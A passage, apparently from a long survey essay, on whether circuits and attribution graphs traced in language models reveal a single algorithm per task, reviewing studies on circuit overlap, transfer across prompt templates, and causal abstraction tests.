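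The model may not follow this rule exactly. When the team suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98, although 88 is the number ending in 8 that is closest to 92. This is weak evidence against the rule because "about 92" is only a rough label, but the rule also leaves out other features. One promotes "simple" numbers, such as small numbers, multiples of 100 and 360. It is hard to see how this helps the model add 36 and 59, and it looks like a kludge.

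Creel worried that kludges can make a tidy account of an algorithm wrong. The tidy rule is a good summary of Haiku's circuit for two-digit sums, because the paths exist and the answers are right. It would be a worse summary of GPT-J, which gets only about 80% of the same sums right. Nikankin and colleagues found that errors in Llama3-8B come less from missing heuristics than from heuristics that promote the correct answer too weakly. To know that model's algorithm, we would have to know where its heuristics are weak as well as what they are for.

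### Beyond addition

Addition was an unusually favourable case because researchers can list every two-digit sum, and a grid can show exactly what each feature does within that set. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled the features from ordinary text alone, they made numerous mistakes. For example, they took a feature for the pair 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually followed. Such mistakes would be much harder to notice when studying refusals, because nobody can list every request that a model might refuse.

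The team had some success with refusals, where they could see features for many specific kinds of harm feeding a general "harmful request" feature. But they found most global connections hard to understand, because of interference and because so much of the interaction between features passes through attention. The number of connections is also a problem, since a transcoder with 30 million features has hundreds of trillions of pairs.

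Later attempts have made limited progress. Golimblevskaia and colleagues keep only connections that are far larger than the rest, use them to predict which tokens will activate a feature, and then run the model to check. This method described features that respond to particular tokens at least as well as standard methods do, without a large dataset. It does not work for the many features in a language model that depend on context.

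Turner and colleagues measured interference much more directly in their one-layer model. They rewrote its 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million virtual weights and estimated how much each one affects the model's output. Removing the least effective 70% raised the prediction loss by only about 0.01, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. However, roughly half of the weights they sampled were helpful on average. Even if we count only those whose benefit was statistically clear, tens of millions remain to be interpreted in a tiny model. They estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, which is still about 8 million weights.

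They also found that a large weight can be misleading even when it isn't interference. One feature fires on line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive inputs came from positions in the text. Position also affected the feature through attention, in almost exactly the opposite way, so the sum of the two effects was nearly constant. Someone who relied on the largest weights would have wrongly concluded that the feature depends on position. Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading global circuits, and that researchers probably need better units than the current features.

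Virtual weights are also connections in the replacement model, which may differ from those in the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this happening with a small artificial network whose circuits were known. The network computed its answer in several steps, but the transcoder represented the computation as a sum of one-step connections. If the same thing happens with a language model, researchers could read every virtual weight correctly and still be wrong about how the language model works.

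One alternative is to train models whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained small models on Python code with most of the weights set to zero. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, were small enough to draw in full. This method avoids the transcoder, but it explains a new model rather than one people already use. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, who found that such circuits can misrepresent the model's computation even when they are small and easy to understand. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) starts from an existing model instead and approximates each of its weight matrices as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros.

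These methods usually begin with a task and look for the circuit that performs it, so they reveal little about behaviour that nobody thought to test. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) instead examines what each weight does before choosing any behaviour to study. This approach comes closest to what the third view requires, since it can cover weights that belong to no known circuit. But Creel's warning that knowing every part may not reveal the algorithm also applies most strongly to this approach.

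## The view that one task may have several algorithms

A fourth view is that a model may use different algorithms for the same task when the wording changes. The earlier views differ on where to look for a model's algorithm, but they are mostly based on the assumption that each task has only one. If the fourth view is right, researchers should study single prompts, or clusters of prompts that the model handles in the same way, and an attribution graph's focus on one prompt becomes an advantage.

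### One circuit for a whole task

Much of the evidence comes from the indirect object task. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small in 2023, and the task has since become a standard test for new methods. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) cites that work and describes the algorithm as finding all the names, removing any that are repeated and outputting the rest.

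The circuits in this literature are coarser than attribution graphs, because their nodes are usually whole attention heads and MLPs rather than features. To find a circuit, researchers write many prompts for a task and pair each with a corrupted version. In the example, the corrupted version might have a third person give the drink, so that nothing favours Mary over John. Researchers score each edge by how much it contributes to the change in output between the two versions, average the scores over all the prompts, and keep the highest-scoring edges. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, object that this procedure never checks whether the model processed all the prompts in the same way. It returns one circuit even if the model used two mechanisms.

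The usual test of such a circuit is its faithfulness, or how much of the model's behaviour it reproduces by itself:

faithfulness = [ m(circuit) − m(baseline) ] ÷ [ m(full model) − m(baseline) ]

Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Researchers measure m for the circuit by running the circuit on the real prompt while holding the rest of the model at its values from the corrupted prompt. They measure the baseline by holding the whole model at those values.

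Suppose m is 5 for the full model, 1 for the baseline and 4 for the circuit. The faithfulness is (4 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 0.75. A circuit can score above 1 if it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model, and below 0 if it does worse than the baseline. The score becomes erratic when the full model barely distinguishes the two prompts. If m were 1.1 for the full model, the same circuit would score 30. Wu and colleagues found single prompts on which a circuit's score was about 20 away from the ideal of 1, and they attribute such extreme cases mainly to small denominators, not to missing edges.

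A circuit's high score doesn't show that the model has only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box (entity binding) and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and one found on the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit combined two mechanisms, with 15% of its edges shared only with the addition circuit and 55% only with the box circuit. Averaging over both tasks does not always produce a circuit that scores well on both. With a cruder way of scoring edges, the mixed circuit scored only 0.08 on the boxes.

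Researchers compare circuits using Jaccard overlap, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits that each have 100 edges and share 60 have an overlap of 60 ÷ 140, or about 0.43. Unlike faithfulness, overlap doesn't compare what the circuits do.

### Sorting prompts by their circuits

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging. Their method explains why attention heads attend where they do, which a standard attribution graph does not. For a head that attends from one token to another, the method works as follows:

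1. It breaks the head's input into contributions from earlier components, each along one of the directions to which the head is sensitive. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
2. It ranks the candidates by how much they increase the attention between the two tokens.
3. It removes the highest-ranked candidates until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit.
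4. It repeats the process for the earlier heads that sent those signals.

The method uses one run of the original model and needs no transcoder, but it does not trace what caused an MLP to send a signal.

The team wrote 3,000 prompts for the indirect object task, with 15 wordings, two name orders and 100 prompts for each combination. In one order the recipient comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". In the other the giver comes first, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The team traced every prompt that a model answered correctly and clustered the circuits by Jaccard overlap.

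The circuits clustered differently in each of the three models. GPT-2 Small's circuits formed two clean clusters, one for each name order, and wording made no clear difference within them. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording, with little sign of name order. Gemma-2 2B's circuits showed some tendency to separate by name order, but several clusters mixed both name orders and different wordings. A researcher therefore can't assume that a prompt change that matters in one model will matter in another.

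To see how the clusters differed in GPT-2 Small, the team also compared one representative circuit from each, the one with the smallest average distance from the rest of its cluster. Head (9,9), which copies the recipient's name to the output, appears in both circuits but receives very different signals. In the prompt about Jack and Kelly, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair, and head (9,9) attends to "Kelly" because of that mark. This cannot work for Justin, who comes first. In the circuit for Justin's prompt, the signals carry more general cues about parallel structure and about which token would complete the sequence.

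The descriptions of the signals are much less certain than the measured difference between them. A language model wrote each description after seeing text in which the signal was strong. For the "second item" signal, this text included computer code with variables named x and y, and a passage about the proteins IRS-1 and IRS-2. In a larger check, where a different model wrote the descriptions, they reliably distinguished such text from random text for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma.

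Separate clusters may also reflect the same algorithm. Two Pythia clusters, one for people "working at" a place and one for people "commuting to" it, had very similar representative circuits. The main difference was that "commuting to" adds an extra "to", and the model used an additional step to mark which "to" introduces the recipient. It seems more natural to call this one algorithm with an extra step than two algorithms.

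How distinct the clusters look also depends on how finely researchers describe the circuits. They can describe a circuit in GPT-2 Small using the model's 156 heads and MLPs, the 10,296 possible edges between them, or the 658,944 combinations of an edge and a direction. The clusters were clearest with the last of these, the finest description. Translating the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese gave a similar result. A multilingual model, mGPT, used mostly the same heads and MLPs in all four languages, but its signals were partly specific to each language. Its circuits still clustered first by name order and then by language.

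### Is a circuit for the whole task attainable?

Wu and colleagues found an even sharper division in subject-verb agreement, where a model has to follow "The keys from the drawers" with a plural verb. They traced circuits for 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 Small, using many templates, or fixed sentence patterns. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Circuits also varied with the template in Pythia-160M, and in both models on two other tasks, including the indirect object task.

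They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can have an unlimited number of templates. They also warn that changing a circuit to control a model may not work on untested templates. In one case, they used a circuit found on one prompt to encourage a plural verb on another, but the model favoured a singular verb.

The warning about control is well supported, but the conclusion about comprehensive circuits goes further than the evidence. An unlimited number of templates could still share a limited number of circuits. In their main example, all the templates fell into two groups, and in GPT-2 Small, Franco and colleagues' 15 wordings shared the same two clusters. A short list of circuits could cover the task if new templates nearly always joined an existing cluster, but not if they kept forming new ones, as the results for Pythia might suggest. Researchers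 would have to keep adding templates and count the clusters to find out, and none of these studies reports doing so.

Training might also make a model use fewer circuits. Wu and colleagues tested this on Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models, hoping that fewer connections would force the model to reuse one circuit for many templates. The overlap between templates rose as the models became sparser. But on one task, the overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a similar amount, so the models may just have put different mechanisms into the same few parts.

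### Testing a circuit on another version of the task

Two circuits that share few edges might still do the same job, so a stronger test is whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. Rai and colleagues ran this test on four tasks in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 32 variants that changed a task's complexity, syntax or subject matter. In the indirect object task, for example, they added a third person, switched to the passive voice, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

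They found a circuit for each variant using 600 prompts, keeping 5% of the model's edges. They tested each circuit on 200 new prompts from its own variant and from related ones. A circuit failed to transfer if it scored lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than expected from the choice of test prompts. The table shows the outcomes for all 136 pairs of variants.

| Task | Transfer in both directions | Transfer in one direction | No transfer |
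|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the failures were large. In one set of entity-binding variants, each prompt listed eight objects in eight boxes, and the variants differed in which box the question was about. On questions about the eighth box, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for that variant scored 0.93, while its circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.27. A graph for a question about the first box could therefore be a poor guide to how the model answers a question about the eighth.

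The 86 one-way transfers are weaker evidence for several algorithms than they may seem, because 70 of them come from entity binding, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. One-way transfer is also ambiguous, since one variant's mechanism may include the other's. With the two name orders in GPT-2 Small, for example, the giver-first circuit scored 0.55 on recipient-first prompts, close to the 0.59 of their own circuit. The recipient-first circuit scored 0.52 on giver-first prompts, far below the 0.85 of their own circuit.

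But the recipient-first circuit scored only 0.59 on its own prompts, so it lost only 0.07 when tested on giver-first prompts. It failed mainly because the giver-first circuit scored much higher on those prompts. GPT-2 may use different mechanisms for the two orders, as Franco and colleagues' clusters suggest, or 5% of the edges may be too few to capture what it does when the recipient comes first.

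Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs with no transfer as their strongest evidence for distinct mechanisms. Changing names to letters produced such a pair in all three models. In GPT-2 Small, the shortfalls were 27 and 12.7 percentage points, against a margin of 4. Other shortfalls were much closer to the margin. For one entity-binding pair, the shortfall in one direction was 5.9 points, against a margin of 5.3. In sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list, every pair transferred in both directions. The models may therefore have one mechanism for some tasks and several for others.

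The team also tried to find the divisions without using variant labels, by grouping prompts according to which edges mattered most on each one. This separated the two variants well in all seven pairs with no transfer. For four of the seven, the circuits found on the resulting groups clearly worked on different variants. But for the pairs that transferred in one or both directions, the groups were often no more informative than random ones.

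### Small changes of wording

Most of these variants change more than a few words. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) tested smaller changes as a check in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, their study of models that grade text. They traced circuits in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B for rating a sentence's grammar, the similarity of two sentences, and whether one sentence follows from another. They then reworded the instructions and traced the circuits again. For instance, they changed "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5."

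Rewording the instruction made little difference in Qwen2.5-7B. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the circuits found with the old and new wording had an overlap of 0.75, with 200 edges per circuit. Circuits traced on two halves of the original data had an overlap of 0.65 to 0.70, so rewording the instruction changed the circuit no more than using different examples did.

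In a second test, the team also renamed the labels in the prompt, for example from "Premise" and "Hypothesis" to "Statement A" and "Statement B", and rephrased the question further. The overlap fell to 0.52. For sentence similarity, with only the top 50 edges, it fell from 0.62 after the simpler rewording to 0.18. The old and new labels mean much the same to a human reader, so people can't rely on whether two prompts seem to ask the same question to predict whether the circuit will change. The heads and MLPs changed less than the edges. With 200 edges per circuit, the overlap in heads and MLPs was at least 0.55 in every test.

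### Variation that comes from the method

One objection to all these results is that the methods for finding circuits are unstable, so two circuits may differ even if the model did the same thing. This is partly true. When Rai and colleagues split the prompts for one variant into two halves and found a circuit for each, the overlap was only 0.58. Two random sets, each containing 5% of the edges, would have an overlap of 0.026. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of variants that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one. These values are so close to 0.58 that they are hardly evidence of a difference in the model. The seven pairs with no transfer had overlaps between 0.30 and 0.48, which are harder to attribute to unstable methods.

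The margin in the transfer test accounts for how much a fixed circuit's score varies with the choice of test prompts, but not for how much the circuit itself would change if researchers looked for it again on new prompts. Some of the narrow failures might therefore disappear if researchers repeated the experiment.

Wu and colleagues address the problem more directly by developing a new way of scoring edges. With this method, circuits from different samples of the same template matched each other at least as closely as circuits found with the standard method, and often more closely. Wu and colleagues then used the new method to compare templates. Circuits within each group of agreement templates overlapped substantially, so instability alone cannot explain why circuits from different groups shared almost nothing.

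Changing the method can change the resulting circuit more than rewording the prompt does. Feldhus and colleagues traced the same judging tasks with two closely related methods and found that the circuits had an average overlap of 0.42. In a small comparison, circuits from a third method, which tests edges by removing them one at a time, had an overlap of only 0.02 to 0.05 with those from the other two. Speaking of "the" circuit is therefore risky even for one prompt. But the choice of method cannot by itself explain the differences between wordings, because each study used the same method on all the wordings it compared. Wu and colleagues used very different methods from Franco and colleagues, and both groups found that circuits depend on the template. That general finding is therefore more secure than any particular list of edges or count of clusters.

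### Several algorithms or one with branches

Whether a model with several circuits for a task has several algorithms depends partly on how one counts. A program that checks the form of its input and then follows one of two procedures has, in Creel's sense, a single algorithm with two branches. Wu and colleagues describe the pattern in much the same way, as using algorithm A for template A and algorithm B for template B. To have functional transparency, a person would need to know each branch and what leads the model to take it. The model may have no separate step that chooses a branch. In GPT-2 Small, for example, head (9,9) may just respond to whatever signals the earlier components send.

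Wu and colleagues suggest redefining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would avoid averaging over different mechanisms, but each task would then have one circuit by definition. Researchers would still need to find out which prompts belong to which task, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to do this.

A claim based on an attribution graph may therefore be true of a cluster of prompts but false of the task. Suppose someone makes a graph for the sentence about Mary and John in GPT-2 Small and confirms it with interventions. Franco and colleagues' clusters give some reason to think that the account also applies to other wordings in which the recipient comes first, but not to those in which the giver comes first. In Pythia, a graph for the same sentence might apply to both name orders but only to one wording. The graph itself does not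 show which of these is the case.

Comparing two graphs by eye may not show the difference either. Because a standard graph holds attention fixed, the graphs for Kelly and Justin could look alike even though head (9,9) found the two names in different ways. And graphs that share no features may still represent the same step, as with the word "during".

All of these prompts came from templates, and the largest model in the comparisons had 12 billion parameters. Franco and colleagues suspect that Gemma-2 2B's circuits depend on finer details of the prompt than name order or wording. If the same is true of the much larger models that people use every day, what one graph shows may not hold even for other prompts from the same template.

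## When two different circuits count as one algorithm

A model may use the same algorithm on two prompts even if their circuits look different. Creel noted that programmers can write one algorithm in many languages and with many arrangements of parts. Circuits that vary with a prompt's wording might therefore be several algorithms, or one algorithm that the network carries out with different components. If there is only one, a graph for one prompt can describe it well even when the next prompt's graph has hardly any of the same features; otherwise, the graph describes only one of several algorithms.

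### A formal test

In *Causal Abstraction*, Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out a test of whether a network carries out a given procedure. It needs three things:

1. A high-level procedure, written as a few variables with a rule for computing each one from the others.
2. A mapping from the network to those variables. It assigns a group of neurons, or a direction in the network's activity, to each variable, and translates the activity there into a value.
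3. Interchange interventions. Researchers run the network on one input, the base, but set one group of neurons to the values it had on another input, the source. They make the matching change in the procedure and compare the two outputs.

The procedure is an abstraction of the network if the results match for every such swap. This suggests that two circuits carry out the same procedure if that procedure is an abstraction of both. Each circuit has its own mapping to the procedure, so the two may have no neurons in common.

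*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose researchers think the network first computes x + y and then adds z, and have found activity that seems to store x + y. They use 1, 2, 3 as the base input and 4, 5, 7 as the source input. In the source run, x + y is 9, so copying that activity into the base run should change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If the activity instead stores y + z, its value in the source run is 12, and the output should be 1 + 12 = 13.

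Some swaps don't distinguish the two hypotheses. With 4, 5, 6 as the source, both predict 12, so researchers need to test many pairs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) states the condition for all pairs of base and source inputs. If x, y and z range from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs.

A single run corresponds to a pair whose base and source are the same input. The swap then replaces the activity with itself, so the test only checks that the network gives the right output. An attribution graph describes a single run, so it cannot pass the test by itself, however detailed it is. Swapping Texas for California features came closer, but even with the similar swaps for other places, it covered only a few pairs.

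Researchers usually sample pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the procedure give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies this measure to GPT-2 Small, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer, the network may have added none of the numbers, one of the three possible pairs, or all three, and the paper tests a separate high-level model for each possibility. The task illustrates partially faithful abstractions, which describe a network imperfectly.

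An imperfect score is hard to interpret. If a network followed the procedure on 90% of its inputs and did something else on the rest, it would follow the procedure on both inputs in only 81% of random pairs. A score of about 0.8 could therefore mean that the network has a second procedure for a tenth of its inputs, or that it has one procedure and carries it out unreliably.

### Overlap and transfer

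Most comparisons of circuits in language models use one of two simpler measures, overlap (how many parts the circuits share) or transfer (how well one circuit works on the other's prompts). The two can give very different results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found this by keeping a task fixed and varying only how common its words were.

In their copying task, the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again, and the model should output the target. They grouped the words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training data and added a control that mixed the bands. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they searched for a circuit three times in all five conditions, which gave them 75 circuits.

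In the largest model, the average overlap was only 0.37 between circuits from different bands and 0.39 between circuits from the same band, so most of the variation came from the search itself. The remaining difference was small but statistically reliable in all five models. Someone who looked only at overlap could have concluded that the models copy rare and common words in different ways.

The transfer results count against that conclusion. The team started with the connections that appeared in every condition and added those found for one band alone. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band's own prompts and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 0.01. The smallest model had the lowest proportion transferred, 81%, but it often fails at the task anyway. Bayat Makou and colleagues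 call the misleading difference in structure "phantom specialization".

They also ran interchange interventions, copying the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and crossing bands made almost no difference. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in most of the models the swap was at one of the last few layers, where the residual stream may contain little more than the answer. If so, the swap would work equally well even if the model had reached the answer in two different ways.

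Whole circuits did not always transfer in both directions. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but the reverse transfer scored only 71.7%. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. Size can't explain the one-way transfers that Rai and colleagues found, since their circuits all kept 5% of the edges. But the word-frequency result does show that one-way transfer can occur without two mechanisms.

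A finding of no difference is informative only if the tests could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of those, removing attention heads damaged only the copying and removing MLPs damaged only the recall, which confirmed that the two rules used different routes.

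The tests detected the difference in all six. Circuits from separate searches on the same rule had a transfer score of 0.999 and an overlap of 0.79. Across the two rules, the overlap was 0.21, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer score of −0.056. The two transfer scores measure slightly different things, because the first is for whole circuits and the second is only for the rule-specific connections. Whole circuits scored 0.577 on the other rule, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing between the two rules' answers.

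The routes in these models were unusually distinct, so the control does not show that the tests would find a subtler division in an ordinary language model. Also, few people would expect a change in word frequency to require a new algorithm. The study provides strong evidence against inferring different mechanisms from low overlap, but little evidence about whether changes in sentence structure bring in a new mechanism.

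Setting its results beside those of Rai and colleagues makes the problem with overlap clearer:

| Circuits compared | Overlap | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues' pairs with transfer in both directions | 0.54 (median) | Yes |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues' rare and common words, largest model | 0.37 | Mostly |
| Rai and colleagues' seven pairs with no transfer | 0.30 to 0.48 | No |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying and recall | 0.21 | No |

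An overlap of 0.37 occurred with good transfer in one study but falls within the range for failed transfer in the other. The studies used different models, methods and circuit sizes, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but those differences are another reason to doubt that any cut-off would work in general.

Transfer is better evidence, but it doesn't settle whether two algorithms are the same either. If a model had learned one addition procedure twice, with separate neurons for digits and for words, each circuit would fail on the other's prompts even though the algorithm was the same. A circuit can also transfer because it contains two mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues' mixed circuit for addition and boxes did. Causal abstraction avoids both problems in principle, because it compares each circuit with a stated procedure.

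### How far circuits carry over

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that one circuit can serve many kinds of sentence. It describes a circuit of just 18 neurons and one attention head that Pythia-1b uses to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". Ten neurons at the subject respond to plurals, the attention head carries this information to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons there raise or lower the scores of the verb forms.

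To test the circuit, the researchers gave its components the values they had in a matching sentence whose subject was singular instead of plural, or the reverse. They compared the effect of this swap with the effect of changing the subject itself, using the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for the original verb to its probability for the alternative. This averaged 3.48 with the original subject, −3.48 with the changed subject, and −2.29 after the swap. The circuit therefore accounted for (3.48 + 2.29) ÷ (3.48 + 3.48), or 83%, of the effect of changing the subject.

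The circuit did about as well on sentences with a different structure. It scored 89% and 80% on two kinds of relative clause, 78% on sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and 82% on 80 examples from Wikipedia. It scored 82% with new subjects and 85% with new verbs. Values taken from sentences with relative clauses also worked well in the original sentences, at 95% and 97%, but values from the simplest sentences reached only 59%.

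The exception was adding an adverb after the second noun, as in "The keys to the cabinet often". The model still strongly preferred the right verb, but the circuit accounted for only 42% of the effect, and on average the swap no longer reversed the preference. With five other changes, such as adding an adjective or a longer distracting phrase, the circuit accounted for between 81% and 88% of the effect. Yao and colleagues suggest that the last group of neurons may be specific to verbs that come directly after a noun phrase.

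In this study, researchers looked for one circuit and checked how broadly it applied. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, instead tested whether shared circuit parts predict success. They gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, 2,000 addition and subtraction problems written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

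For each model, the team took the 1% of MLP units that contributed most to its answers in digits and compared them with the top 1% for each language. The average overlap was 0.145 for English, meaning the circuits shared about a quarter of their units, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. The languages ranked in the same order by accuracy. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.005. Models with more overlap tended to do better in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the correlation for Italian was not statistically significant.

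On individual problems written in words, a model that made little use of its digit circuit almost always got the answer wrong. Heavy use of the circuit made a correct answer more likely but did not guarantee one. If the models had a second good procedure for words, they should have solved some of these problems without the digit circuit. This supports the idea that the models mostly rely on shared machinery when they succeed. De Varda and colleagues add that they identified which units the formats share, not which algorithm those units carry out.

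The arithmetic result does not conflict with the finding about phantom specialization. Word frequency hardly affected accuracy in the larger copying models, whereas the arithmetic models often failed when the format changed. Overlap in arithmetic may therefore be low because the models lack a working procedure for problems written in words, not because they use a different one.

Neither study used attribution graphs. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) does, but to explain why a concept is detectable inside the model rather than why the model chose a token. Each graph traces the features that raise the score of a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from the residual stream. The paper covers 100 prompts for each of four concepts (toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness) in Gemma-2-2B. The edges varied considerably from graph to graph,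 but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

Palit and colleagues conclude that many circuits share one core. They have good evidence that the circuits share features, but little evidence that they share a procedure. They chose core features that predicted the score, so some enrichment was likely, and they counted how often features appeared without comparing the connections between them. A recurring feature may also have little to do with the concept. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of the 100 cases but was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it probably detects the kind of text rather than sentiment.

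### Why other studies found template-specific circuits

The disagreement with the studies of templates comes partly from what the researchers changed. Using rarer words leaves a sentence's structure intact, while reversing the order of two names changes which cues identify the recipient. The results for subject-verb agreement fit this pattern, since new nouns and verbs had almost no effect but an adverb just before the verb had a large effect.

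Whether two circuits count as one algorithm also depends on the measure used to compare them. Wu and colleagues found two groups of agreement templates in GPT-2 Small whose circuits shared almost no edges, whereas Yao and colleagues found one circuit that worked across several structures in Pythia-1b. Circuits can share few edges and still transfer well, so the two findings may be compatible. But Wu and colleagues also tried to encourage a plural verb with a circuit from another prompt, and it didn't work. A difference in measures can't explain that result, because it was a failure of transfer.

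The models and templates may explain it, since GPT-2 Small has about a tenth as many parameters as Pythia-1b. Yao and colleagues also pruned their circuit by hand and left out a weaker route through another head, and that route might vary more between templates. To separate these explanations, someone would have to measure overlap and transfer on the same templates in the same models.

The copying study even strengthens the case for some template-specific mechanisms. Rai and colleagues might have found different circuits for the seven pairs with no transfer if they had searched again, which raised doubts about those failures. In the copying task, repeated searches on the same band produced very different circuits, but their accuracy on each other's prompts was between 99.0% and 101.7% of their accuracy on their own. Circuits can therefore vary between searches and still transfer. Because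 Rai and colleagues used another method, this result doesn't show that their narrow failures are real, but it makes the large ones harder to dismiss.

### The grain of description

Whether two circuits count as one algorithm also depends on how detailed the description is. "Add the three numbers" fits every network that gets the sums right. "Add x and y, then add z" fits only some of them, and a list of the neurons involved may fit just one. Causal abstraction allows for all these levels of detail, because a mapping can ignore some neurons, treat a group of others as one variable, and treat many patterns of activity as the same value.

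Too much detail can be misleading. *Causal Abstraction* borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo: a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Similarly, a particular connection is a poor candidate for a step in the algorithm if the model does just as well using another.

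A description with too little detail hides differences between algorithms. The same paper describes bubble sort at a level where any list in the right order is a solution. Insertion sort would presumably fit that description too, although it makes different comparisons.

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much the choice of grain can matter. In a strict test, they kept only the connections in a circuit and disrupted the rest. In a looser test, which they say is standard in the field, they kept every outgoing connection of any component with at least one connection in the circuit. For the connections common to all conditions in the largest model, accuracy was about 0.12 on the strict test and 0.97 on the looser one. Someone using the looser test would have concluded that these connections formed a nearly complete circuit.

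The two name orders in GPT-2 Small can likewise be counted as one algorithm or two. In both, head (9,9) copies the recipient's name to the output, so "find the recipient and copy the name" describes both. "Look for the second name in a parallel pair" describes only the prompts in which the giver comes first. The first, coarser description is enough to establish whether the model copies the name from the prompt, but predicting how it will handle three names, or a sentence without a parallel pair, requires the finer one.

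Even at a fixed grain, several algorithms can pass the causal tests for the same network. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study by Méloux and colleagues that found this by examining every candidate explanation of small networks trained on logical functions. A procedure that passes is therefore an accurate description of the network at that grain, but it may not be the only one.

### An experiment for a disputed case

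The adverb in the agreement study would make a good test case. Pythia reads from left to right, so its activity up to "cabinet" is the same in "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet often", and it has already prepared to choose a verb when it reaches "often". It might then get the subject's number directly from "keys" again, as it mostly does without the adverb, or use the result it has already computed at "cabinet". Going back to "keys" would be the same procedure with different neurons for the last step, while using the result at "cabinet" would add an intermediate step.

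Interchange interventions could distinguish these possibilities. Take "The key to the cabinet often" as the base and "The keys to the cabinet often" as the source:

1. Copy the activity at "cabinet" from the source and keep the activity at "key" as it was. If the model uses a relay, it should now prefer a plural verb. If it goes back to the subject, it should still prefer a singular one.
2. Copy the activity at "keys" and keep the activity at "cabinet" as it was. The predictions are now the other way round.

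The researchers would need to repeat both swaps with many nouns and adverbs, and with singular and plural subjects in both roles. They should decide in advance how large an effect counts as success, and check the method on small models trained to use one route or the other. If both swaps partly worked, the model would probably be using both routes.

A clear result for the direct route would suggest that the model uses one algorithm with two sets of final neurons, and researchers could then look for the missing set. If the result clearly supported the relay instead, it would mean that the adverb changes the procedure at this level of detail. Even then, "carry the subject's number to the verb" would correctly describe what the model does with both kinds of sentence.

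## What justifies a general claim from single prompts
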